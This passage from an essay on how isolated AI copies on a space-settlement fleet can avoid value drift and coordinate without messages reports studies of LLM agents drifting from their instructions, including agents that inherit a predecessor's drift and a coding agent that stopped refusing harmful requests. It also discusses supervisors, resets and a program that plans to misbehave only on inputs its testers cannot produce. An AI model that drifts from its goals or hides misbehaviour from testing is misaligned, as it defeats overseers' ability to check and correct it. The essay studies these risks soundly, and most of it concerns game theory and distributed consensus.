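Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drift because the prompt is too far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be imitating their own past behaviour, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

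In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift in 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Some recognised the right goal and still failed to act on it. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently. In a second simulation, where agents decided which emergency patients to treat first, most models recovered after taking over. This matters for a copy that builds successors, because even a successor with intact values might pick up bad habits from its predecessor's records.

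*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a series of 12 programming tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the prompt told the agent to make payment software faster by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the prompt at first, but by the ninth task it was disobeying it in every run. The other two models rarely disobeyed. When the prompt instead favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini drifted from the prompt much less.

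This asymmetry makes it doubtful that GPT-5 mini's values changed at all. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it valued security more than speed to begin with. If so, the comments led it to follow the values it had from training instead of its instructions. A sender who gave copies their goals only as instructions would have the same problem if the copies already had other values.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more alarming figures from 847 simulated workflows, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how fast any real agent drifts.

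None of these tests could show that an agent would stay stable for very long. In the tests where it had to switch goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift in 240 runs. By a standard statistical rule, $n$ runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$, which here is a little over 1% per run. For a 99% chance of keeping its values unchanged for a billion years, a copy would need a risk of change below one in 100 billion per year. Drift might also speed up with experience, or level off, and 12 tasks or 64 steps are too few to tell.

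### Telling drift from a change of mind

Suppose copy 700 discovers crystals that grow, repair themselves and reproduce over thousands of years, and decides to spare the planets they cover. The copy that left Earth would probably have agreed if it had known about them. Suppose instead that copy 700 runs short of metal and comes to believe that only planets with intelligent life deserve protection. Its earlier self would have objected, so this is value drift, although both changes may feel like learning to copy 700.

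A copy that stored its whole mind at launch can check for drift in its values by consulting that stored version. Forethought suggests three signs of drift, and each can be turned into a test.

1. The launch version stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the new wishes contradict them.
2. After hearing a short but faithful summary of the new wishes or the reasoning behind them, the launch version is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
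3. The conclusion depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that the copy itself considers irrelevant.

A clear contradiction is good evidence, but few rules stay clear once the concepts in them have been replaced. For example, the rule "Never mine a planet with living cells" doesn't settle what to do about the crystals.

Showing the launch version a summary would catch more changes, but may also flag improvements. A doctor from 1700 would be horrified to hear that surgeons now stop a patient's heart and cut open the chest, but might approve after learning how the operation works. A longer explanation makes such mistakes less likely, but exposes the launch version to more of whatever may have caused the drift.

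To test whether order matters, a copy can start several launch versions and give each the same arguments in a different sequence. If they disagree, and all think the sequence shouldn't matter, at least some of them reached their conclusions by accident. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a clever but bad argument might persuade them in any order.

The copy should consult its launch version, not last year's version, because small losses compound. If each of 100 revisions kept 99% of what the previous version cared about, every step would look harmless, but only about 37% of the original values would remain.

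Every copy carries the same launch version, which also gives the fleet a common standard. Two copies that ask it the same question in the same words will get the same answer. But they will describe different galaxies to it, and one may describe its galaxy better than the other.

### What an isolated copy can do about drift

A copy that runs a galaxy could organise itself as an institution made up of many AI systems. Forethought would prefer such an institution to have one central source that interprets its goals, so that its members don't develop slightly different values. Galaxies separated by a horizon can't share a source, so each needs its own.

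A copy could regularly reset its worker programs to a state it has already tested. A program that runs a smelter would lose almost nothing in a reset. A program doing research needs to remember its earlier work, and if it reads its notes to catch up, the notes may bring the drift back, as they did for the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests. Resets would also erase any moral insight a program had gained since the last one.

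For important or unfamiliar decisions, the copy could start a fresh instance of its launch version to act as a judge. This judge would have little opportunity to drift if it learned only what it needed for the case. But a judge from Earth might need to study for a long time to understand a dispute in a billion-year-old civilisation, and its values could drift as it studied. Forethought therefore suggests starting several judges, informing them in different ways and letting them discuss the case. If each of nine judges had an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong, a majority would be wrong only about once in 1,100 cases. As with replicas, voting wouldn't help against a mistake that all nine shared.

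Less-informed versions could also constantly supervise better-informed ones. One version might spend years researching a problem while versions that had spent only days on it approved or rejected each new design. The supervisors might not know whether a design was the best one, but they could stop it if it looked disastrous. This slows the work down, and supervisors may veto good ideas they don't understand, including moral ones. They also risk being persuaded by the arguments they are checking. Forethought suggests that tools for reading a program's internal states might reveal a change of goals without exposing the supervisor to the reasons for it.

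Supervisors can test a program by simulating situations it might face, but they can't simulate everything. A billion years of experience would take too long to reproduce. A program could also plan to misbehave only when it sees something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Forethought proposes supervising the program more closely whenever anything like that appears.

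Finally, a copy could refuse to investigate questions that might change its values. Simple programs could detect a troublesome argument and keep it from the rest of the copy, which could then make a safe but inferior choice in any dilemma that depended on the argument. Even incoherent values could survive this way, as long as nobody examined them closely. The copy would permanently give up moral progress on those questions. If it also stopped developing new technology, it might be unable to deal with a dying star or hostile aliens.

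Resetting minds might also harm them. Forethought says many of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and might for artificial ones too. A program reset every day for a billion years would lose its memories 365 billion times. A judge might wake to find everyone it knew long dead, decide one case and then be switched off. The most thorough tests could put thousands of duplicates through stressful situations. Refusing to ask questions avoids most of this. Forethought thinks it may be possible to design minds that resets and tests don't harm, but a copy of a human mind would not be such a mind.

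Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution with all these methods could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Forethought admits that it has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### Whether to prevent drift at all

The same methods that stop drift can also stop a copy from correcting its sender's mistakes. If someone in 1700 who saw nothing wrong with slavery had launched a fleet whose values could never change, it might still be practising slavery across a thousand galaxies billions of years later. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins the long-term future.

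Defenders of fixed values can reply that learning should change an agent's plans but never its final goals, because facts can help an agent achieve its goals but can't determine what those goals should be. This argument works best for an agent whose goals were complete at launch. A copy that has to decide whether crystals are alive can't simply keep its old goal, because that goal never covered the case. And if there are moral facts, as some philosophers believe, an agent could discover that its final goals were wrong.

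Forethought cites the economist Robin Hanson for a different picture of space settlement, in which colonies vary widely and selection favours some over others. On this view, anything that lasts will normally drift. Human values have changed throughout history with no obvious limit, and people today might well dislike where they end up. But stopping the drift might take a measure as drastic as a world government, which could be more dangerous than the drift itself. Protecting the values of individual agents would not be enough, since some agents would still gain influence at the expense of others.

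The fleet already meets part of this requirement. A copy that settles an empty galaxy alone governs it from the start and has no rivals unless it builds them or meets aliens. The danger is that nobody would be there to resist it if its values were bad.

As a compromise, Forethought suggests making an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Even this requires some stability, because otherwise bad values could take over later and become permanent. A sender might fix the launch version, the procedure for approving changes, and a ban on acts that nobody can undo, but leave open what counts as alive. A copy would then have reason to spare a planet that might be alive, since it could still mine the planet a million years later but couldn't reverse the mining. Such a cautious copy will leave a lot of metal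 in the ground on planets that turn out to be dead.

Forethought also points out that a society can start with a little stability and add more as it grows confident about its values. This might work well for a civilisation whose members can talk to one another, but copies that did it after losing contact would each lock in their own conclusions.

How much freedom a sender should allow therefore depends partly on whether reflection leads copies to similar values. Forethought considers it possible that thoughtful institutions would all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they started with. In that case, copies that were free to reflect would converge again without communicating, though perhaps not on the values they had at launch. If different experiences lead copies to different values when they reflect, more freedom will make them diverge further. The sender could look for evidence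 before launch by giving a few hundred copies very different experiences, letting them reflect separately, and checking whether their values had become more similar.

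## Choosing matching or different actions without a message

The thousand copies that all revived the forest had kept their values, but they needed to act differently from one another. In other cases, copies need to do the same thing. Suppose copy 12 and copy 700 can no longer signal each other, but each can still send a ship to any of the hundred galaxies between them. A project in any of these galaxies would need equipment from both ships, so if the ships go to different galaxies, both are wasted. The two copies want the same outcome, but each has to guess which galaxy the other will choose.

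### Focal points and conventions

People often manage to coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. As the American Economic Association recounts, many of them chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, a solution that stands out as the natural one even though nobody has arranged it. Each person chooses noon because they expect the other to think of it, even though ten past would work just as well.

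Conventions also coordinate actions, through habit. The philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to, although another way would have worked as well if everyone had followed it. Driving on the right is an example. New conventions can't form between separated copies, because no copy sees what the others do. The fleet has only the conventions it had at launch and whatever focal points the copies can find for themselves.

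Copies are unusually good at settling on the same choice without a message. A person has to guess what will stand out to a stranger, whereas a copy only has to notice what stands out to itself. The choice doesn't have to be sensible. If copy 12 would pick the first galaxy in the catalogue, so would copy 700, as long as it had the same program and catalogue. Their memories have differed since launch, so different things may now stand out to them, but both can still work out what their shared launch version would have picked from the launch catalogue.

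### Two penny games

Two simple games show the extent of this advantage. In both, two players who cannot communicate each choose heads or tails. Each player wins a point if they choose the same side in the matching game, or different sides in the differing game.

If the players are exact copies in identical rooms, each can reason that the other will choose whatever it chooses. In the matching game, each can therefore pick heads for an arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order, and both win. In the differing game, choosing by the same reasoning makes both lose, so the best either can do is toss a coin, which wins half the time. If the rooms are so alike that the coins also land the same way, the copies always lose.

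If each copy independently chooses heads with probability $p$, the chances of winning are

$$\text{matching: } p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{differing: } 2p(1-p).$$

The chance of matching reaches 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1, but the chance of differing is never more than a half. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of options. It defines a program's *self-agreement rate* as the chance that two separate runs give the same answer. That rate is the program's expected score against itself in a matching game, and 1 minus the rate is its expected score in a differing game. A program that always gives the same answer therefore gets the best possible score when it has to match itself and the worst when it has to differ. For strangers, matching is usually harder. Two people who pick at random from 100 options will differ 99% of the time.

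Experiments with language models show a similar imbalance. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. When matching answers won a reward, two instances of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When different answers won, the models still agreed 27% of the time and people only 4%. The models relied on focal points, choosing the number 1 in about 6% of answers when nothing depended on it and in 79% when they had to match. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy changed the agreement rates by only about two percentage points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues found that models from one family matched better than mixed groups, but that longer reasoning didn't help. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told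 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. Several small models did much worse than random choice when they had to differ, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well, perhaps because one instance played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2.

### Whether the two games are the same

The differing game becomes the matching game if you swap the names of one player's "heads" and "tails". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make the same swap in a game with two levers and treat the two versions as one problem. Game theorists normally assume that the names of the options make no difference. Yet exact copies always win the matching game and cannot reliably win the differing game. Douglas Hofstadter used *superrationality* to mean reasoning from the premise that someone who thinks exactly as I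 do will choose as I do. Such reasoning must treat options differently depending on their names, which breaks a basic rule of standard game theory.

One can object that the games were never the same. Two games are equivalent only relative to the features we choose to preserve, and the important feature here is that both players see exactly the same thing. The obvious reply is that this explains nothing, because we could defend a theory in which the right move depends on sunspots in the same way, by making sunspots part of the game.

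But the names of a copy's options, unlike sunspots, are part of the input to its program, so changing them for one player can affect what that player does. Suppose the sender stores the two revival plans in every ship as A and B, with A as the forest in odd-numbered ships and the reef in even-numbered ships. The copies reason identically, so they all choose A, and both the forest and the reef get revived. Physically swapping the names, which was supposed to make no difference, lets the copies win the differing game. So although the two games have the same payoffs under different names, they are different problems for agents that read the names.

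A different objection is that a copy should never consider the case "I say heads and my copy says tails", because it cannot happen. The copy then has only two outcomes to compare, both saying heads or both saying tails. Either outcome wins the matching game and loses the differing game, so the games plainly differ. However, the rules can be stated without imagining anything impossible. "If the choices differ, both players win" is a true description of the differing game even if the choices never differ. Whether a copy may treat its own choice as settling the other's is a separate question, and the answer also determines what to do in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

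Computer scientists would find the result less surprising because they treat agreement and *symmetry breaking*, which means getting identical agents to do different things, as separate problems, and they have impossibility proofs for identical processes. Exchanging messages wouldn't help two perfectly identical copies, since each would hear exactly what it had just said. If the copies had independent coins, each could toss its coin 64 times and send the other the results as a number, and the copy with the smaller number could say heads. They would tie about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Copies in the fleet can do this before launch but not after they lose contact.

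### A thousand copies and a thousand tasks

Now give the fleet a thousand tasks, such as reviving a thousand different ecosystems, and let each ship carry equipment for any one of them. Doing a task twice adds nothing. If the copies all reason their way to the same choice, they complete one task. If each of $n$ copies picks one of $n$ tasks at random, a given task goes undone with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, so the share they complete is on average

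$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \;\to\; 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

If each copy independently picks a task uniformly at random, two copies will cover on average 75% of two tasks, and a thousand copies will cover 63.2% of a thousand tasks. If each of the thousand tasks were to save a different ecosystem, about 368 ecosystems would be lost while some copies duplicated each other's work. The average would be lower if the copies all favoured the same tasks.

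Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit on the chance that no two copies collide. If $N$ copies choose independently among $K$ tasks, all with the same probabilities, then

$$P(\text{all different}) \le \prod_{m=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right).$$

Whatever program the copies run, the chance that they all choose different tasks is at most 7/8 for two copies and eight tasks, and at most about one in $10^{432}$ for a thousand copies and a thousand tasks.

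Random choice works much better when there are far more copies than tasks. If a thousand copies had each tossed a coin to decide between the forest and the reef, the chance of losing either would have been less than one in $10^{300}$. But the sender would need about 11,500 ships to have a 99% chance of completing all thousand tasks this way.

The coin flips also have to be independent. Most programs compute "random" numbers from a starting number, called a *seed*, so two copies with the same seed get the same numbers. Each copy would have to take its seed from something the others don't share, such as electrical noise in its own hardware or the positions of the stars around it.

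Serial numbers solve the problem if the copies also have a rule that connects each number to a task. If copy 1 does task 1, copy 2 does task 2 and so on, the fleet completes every task with a thousand ships. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, two instances of a language model had to collect eight coloured balls, and neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. Calling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help. With randomness switched off, they never finished a game, because both kept choosing the same ball. Yuan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that had each instance work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that fitted its role. With some randomness allowed, teams using this prompt finished 99.3% of games of this type, compared with 40.7% under a standard prompt. These teams could try again after a collision, but separated copies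 would never find out that they had collided.

Copies with serial numbers can each take a different task if they all use the same rule for matching numbers to tasks. A thousand tasks can be assigned to a thousand copies in an enormous number of ways, and any of them works if every copy picks the same one. Copies are good at making the same choice, so if the sender had numbered both the ships and the tasks but forgotten to write the rule, they would probably all think of giving each ship the task with its own number.

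To divide tasks by number, each copy has to know where its number ranks among the others. A copy without a serial number could invent a long random one after losing contact, and it would almost certainly be unique. But the copy wouldn't know whether its number was the smallest or the five-hundredth smallest, so it couldn't tell which task was its own.

A fixed assignment also leaves gaps when copies are lost. If 100 of the thousand are destroyed, the survivors complete 900 tasks but can't take over the other 100, because they don't know which ones those are. Still, 900 copies choosing at random would complete only about 594. The sender can assign two copies to each of its most important tasks. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing both is 1%.

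### What a shared random seed adds

If every ship carries the same seed or the same list of random digits, identical copies still act alike, because they all read the same digit. The table compares a shared seed with the other aids, assuming the copies make the best use of each.

| What the copies have besides the same program | Matching game | Differing game | Tasks completed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
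| Nothing else | Always win | Always lose | 1 |
| A shared seed | Always win | Always lose | 1 |
| Private random numbers | Always win | Win half the time | About 632 |
| Serial numbers and a rule | Always win | Always win | 1,000 |

Copies with serial numbers and a shared random seed can shuffle which copy takes which action, so that no one can predict the assignment without knowing the seed. That could be useful against a hostile outsider. Otherwise, copies with the same values gain nothing from shuffling on average. The expected value of a randomly chosen plan is an average over the plans that might be selected, and at least one of those must be as good as the average, so the sender could write that plan down instead.

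Shared randomness is more valuable when the copies' interests conflict. Suppose two copies each want only their own happiness and, before launch, must choose between a good ship and a poor one without talking. If they board different ships, the one on the good ship gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both board the same ship, neither can leave and both get 0. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the only equilibrium where both copies use the same strategy, each boards the good ship with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of only 0.75.

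If both copies can see the next digit on a shared list, they can do much better. When the digit is odd, the copy with the lower serial number takes the good ship, and when it is even, the other does. Each copy's expected payoff is now 2. A copy sent to the poor ship has no reason to switch, because it would get 0 instead of 1. A traffic light works the same way, since each driver would like to go first but both do better by obeying the signal.

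Game theorists call such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Some device draws a joint plan at random and tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that the device tells copy 12 to do $a$ and copy 700 to do $b$, and let $u(a,b)$ be what copy 12 then gets. For every instruction $a$ and every alternative $a'$, copy 12 must satisfy

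$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,\left[u(a,b)-u(a',b)\right] \ge 0,$$

and the same must hold for copy 700 with its own payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' instructions are independent. Selfish copies would have most use for such a device before launch, while they still compete.

### When the copies don't share labels

All of these methods rely on shared names, such as "heads", "task 5" or "the first galaxy in the catalogue". Over billions of years, copies may rename things, reorder their lists or lose the original catalogue. Researchers in machine learning study a similar problem called *zero-shot coordination*, in which separately trained agents must work together on the first attempt. Their designers can agree on a general training method, but not on what each agent will do.

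Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with a lever game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Copies with a common list would choose the first lever that pays 1 and always get 1. Without common names, the nine levers look alike, so each player can only pick among them at random. The expected payoffs are

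$$\text{one of the nine: } \tfrac{1}{9}\times 1\approx 0.11, \qquad \text{the odd one out: } 1\times 0.9=0.9.$$

Both players should pull the lever that pays less, because it is the only one they can both identify. They should do this even if it paid only 0.12. If all ten levers paid 1, the players could expect only 0.1, so lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 makes their expected payoff nine times higher. Similarly, copies 12 and 700 might do best to send their ships to the one ring-shaped galaxy between them, even if it took more fuel to reach than the others.

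Hu and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, *other-play*. Ordinary *self-play* trains a program with a partner that learns alongside it, so the two can settle on any of the nine levers. In other-play, the partner's labels for interchangeable options are randomly shuffled. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected payoff and $\phi$ is a random shuffle, other-play looks for the policies that maximize

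$$E_\phi\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

In the lever game, programs trained by self-play scored 1 with their training partners but failed with programs from other training runs. Programs trained by other-play scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, ask more generally which matching problems players can solve by reasoning alone. Their players share no customs or names for the options, and might come "from different galaxies". In one game, player 1 has three options and player 2 has five. Player 1's option A wins only with player 2's option A. Player 1's B wins with two of player 2's other options, and C wins with the remaining two. B and C offer more ways to win, but without names the players can't tell them apart, so aiming for them would succeed only half the time. If both players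 avoid options they can't distinguish, they both choose A and always win.

Some games have more than one sensible solution. Goranko and colleagues describe one in which each player has three options. The first option wins only if the other player also chooses their first, while the second and third each win with either the other player's second or third. A player might look for the option with the most ways to win, or for the simplest winning pair. Either principle guarantees a win if both players follow it, but they lose if each follows a different one. Goranko and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say where pure reason ends and convention begins. They also note that all these games would be easy if players could use names and had agreed beforehand to take the alphabetically first winning combination.

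Other-play leaves some ties of this kind unbroken. Treutlein and colleagues give an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Without common names for the levers, they must choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they choose at random again. Players who both use the same rule score 0.5 on average, whichever rule it is, so other-play rates the two rules equally. But if one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their average score falls to −0.5.

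Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking function, a fixed formula that scores the equally good policies and picks the highest-scoring one. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking is the best possible method when players share an algorithm but no labels, and it came close to the theoretical optimum in their experiments. They are still dissatisfied with it because the formula is arbitrary and independent designers would have to agree on it in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to make unnecessary. Copies of one program don't have this difficulty because they already share the formula, and they can use it for as long as they keep that part of the program unchanged.

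Knowing that they are copies can also make agents wrongly confident that they share a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The first player can switch on a light for free, though the players have never agreed what the light means, or pay 5 to let the other see the animal. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, so showing the animal guarantees a profit of 5. GPT-5.2 chose this safe option about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical instance of itself. Otherwise it switched the light on whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Whoever sends out the copies could prevent this by writing the code down before launch.

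## What distributed computing proves about agreement without messages

A sender can write down before launch what a signal will mean, but not what the copies will discover afterwards. Suppose the sender wants copies 12 and 700 to work on the same one of two projects, A or B, and to choose it in the light of what they find after losing contact. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines, call this problem *consensus*. Each running program, or *process*, starts with an input, such as "A looks better", and must produce an output. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, give three requirements:

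- *Agreement*: every process outputs the same value.
- *Validity*: every output is a value that some process had as its input.
- *Termination*: every process eventually outputs a value.

If no messages can pass between the copies, no program meets all three.

1. A copy's output can depend only on its own input and on what it has carried since launch, including any random numbers.
2. If both copies have input A, validity requires both to output A, because nobody has any other input.
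3. A copy with input A can't tell whether the other has A or B, so it must output A in either case. Likewise, a copy with input B must output B.
4. If copy 12 has A and copy 700 has B, they therefore output different values, which violates agreement.

Random numbers don't help, since step 2 holds however they come out.

The sender has to give up one of the requirements. If every copy always outputs A, the copies agree but ignore what they have found. The sender could instead allow some disagreement, as in *k-set agreement*, where the processes may output up to $k$ different values in total. For isolated copies this helps only if $k$ is at least the number of different inputs, because validity still forces each copy to output its own input.

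Which requirement to drop depends on how reliable the copies' evidence is. Suppose the work succeeds only if both copies choose the better project, that A and B are equally likely to be better, and that each copy's evidence independently points to the better project with probability $q$. A fixed plan succeeds half the time. Following the evidence succeeds with probability $q^2$, which is 81% if $q$ is 90% but only 36% if $q$ is 60%. The copies should follow their evidence only if $q$ is above about 71%.

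### Two generals

An older problem allows messages, but they can get lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

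No exchange of messages is enough to let the generals coordinate an attack. Suppose they could attack after $d$ messages had arrived, where $d$ is the smallest number that works. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't arrive, since they always attack together. So $d-1$ messages would have been enough, which is a contradiction unless $d$ is zero. But $d$ can't be zero, because the generals start with no plan to attack. They therefore never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

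The only assumption a sender can change is that the generals start with no plan. If they had agreed the day before to attack at dawn, they would not have needed a messenger.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$", $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$", and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* if all of these hold:

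$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

"Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment" proves that whenever two generals who must attack together do attack, their attack must be common knowledge: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one of these levels, so no finite number of messages is enough. More generally, if any message might get lost, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

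Some facts can become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses also mention information that designers put into processors before the processors join the system. A plan for what to do in the billionth year combines the two, if the copies' clocks are accurate.

It also matters how the copies get the plan. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each now realises that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. If the father had told each child privately,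 his remark would have been useless, since Alice would not have known that Bob had heard it. Similarly, if a sender put the same plan in each ship's sealed orders, copy 12 would not know whether copy 700 had it. The sender can avoid this by putting the plan in the shared program and telling the copies that it is there.

Messages help if the generals accept a small risk of acting differently. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a method by Varghese and Lynch that uses $r$ rounds of messages. One general picks a random whole number from 1 to $r$, called the key, and includes it in every message. Each general keeps a level, which rises as they learn more about what the other has heard. The two levels never differ by more than one. At the end, a general attacks only if both want to attack and that general knows the key and has a level at least as high as the key. The generals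 act differently only if the key falls between their levels. The chance of this is at most $1/r$, as long as the enemy can't choose which messages to stop based on the key.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, prove that no method can reduce the risk of disagreement below $1/r$ after $r$ rounds of messages if any general's wish not to attack must prevent the attack. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, which could exchange about 70 messages with home before contact ended, could therefore reduce the risk to about 1.4% at best. Varghese and Lynch's slightly weaker limit, $1/(r+1)$, equals 1 when there are no rounds of messages, so every program is then certain to fail in some case.

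### Late messages and missing ones

Consensus can be impossible even if every message arrives. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves this for deterministic processes without synchronised clocks. Messages may take any length of time, and at most one process may stop without warning, so the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. Under these conditions, any program that never produces disagreement and can reach either outcome has a possible run in which it never decides.

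A state is open if both outcomes are still possible. Fischer and his co-authors first show that some starting state is open. If none were, one could start with inputs that lead to one outcome and change them one at a time into inputs that lead to the other, and at some point changing a single process's input would flip the outcome. But if that process stopped at the start, the others would have to decide without knowing its input, so they would reach the same outcome either way. They then show that any waiting message can arrive at some moment that leaves the state open. An unlucky order of delivery can therefore keep the processes undecided forever, even though every message arrives.

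This theorem applies to the fleet while it is still in contact. Engineers get around it by assuming that the network will eventually work reliably for long enough. Gilbert and Lynch note that consensus is then possible if fewer than half the processes crash. In a fleet of a thousand, at least 501 copies would have to keep working and stay in contact, which is impossible after separation because no copy can reach another.

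The CAP theorem (short for consistency, availability and partition tolerance) shows that a network that has split into parts cannot guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that the answers are the same as if one central machine had handled every request in turn. Availability means that every request eventually gets an answer. Suppose the copies try to share a register, a single stored value that anyone can read or change through any copy. Copy 12 might have changed the value to 5 or to 6 after losing contact. Copy 700 observes the same thing in both cases, so anyone who asks it for the current value will get a wrong answer in at least one of them, or no answer.

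During a temporary split, a system can delay its answers until the network recovers, as *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes. Copies separated by a permanent horizon would wait forever. Under the CAP theorem, however, isolated copies can still answer some kinds of question consistently. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns the first hundred decimal places of π, which any number of isolated machines can provide.

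| Result | What happens to messages | Other main assumptions | What no program can guarantee | Does it bear on a permanent break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus without messages | None arrive | Outputs must come from the inputs | Agreement | Yes, directly |
| Two generals | Any may get lost | There is no plan beforehand, and each general must be certain | A joint attack | Yes, but a plan made beforehand avoids it |
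| Fischer, Lynch and Paterson | All arrive, after unknown delays | One process may stop, and there are no clocks or random numbers | A decision | No, it concerns delay and failure |
| CAP | None cross the split, for a time or forever | Every request needs an answer | Correct answers from a shared register | Yes, and waiting no longer helps |

### Identical processes

Copies sometimes need one of them to act differently from the rest. In *leader election*, exactly one process must declare itself leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that this is impossible in a ring of identical processes that follow fixed rules, have no names or numbers, and can send messages only to their neighbours. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives a short proof. All the processes start in the same state. If they begin a round in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and end the round in the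 same state. So as soon as one declares itself leader, they all do.

This argument fails if each process can toss its own coin and compare results with the others, as the copies could before launch. Even then, the processes can't be sure of electing a leader by any fixed deadline, because all the coins might land the same way until then.

Without messages, the copies' states may differ, but no copy can find out how. If each of $n$ copies declares itself leader with probability $1/n$, the chance that exactly one does so is

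$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The chance of electing exactly one leader by random choice, without messages, is 50% for two copies and about 37% for a thousand. The copies can't retry after a failure, because they never learn that it failed. Empty messages don't always improve these odds. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) shows that if processes have no names and can send only empty signals, and their network is two mirror-image halves joined by a link, no method that always finishes can elect a leader more than half the time. Two copies that never communicate can do equally well by tossing coins. Serial numbers remove the problem, since the copy with the lowest number can be the leader.

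### What copies can do without coordinating

Engineers often need several machines to hold the same data. The standard solution is a *replicated state machine*, in which every machine starts in the same state, runs the same program, and processes the same inputs in the same order. If the program is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same result, the machines stay identical. Getting them to agree on the list of inputs is difficult and normally requires a consensus protocol.

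A single source can provide the list instead. For part of the fleet's journey, the sender on Earth can still reach two copies on opposite sides of the sky that can no longer reach each other. If the sender broadcasts numbered orders, both copies will process the same list and stay consistent. They would have to keep this part of their memory separate from local discoveries, which will differ. A gap in the numbers would reveal a lost order, but a copy couldn't ask for it again while contact is one-way, so the sender should repeat each order many times.

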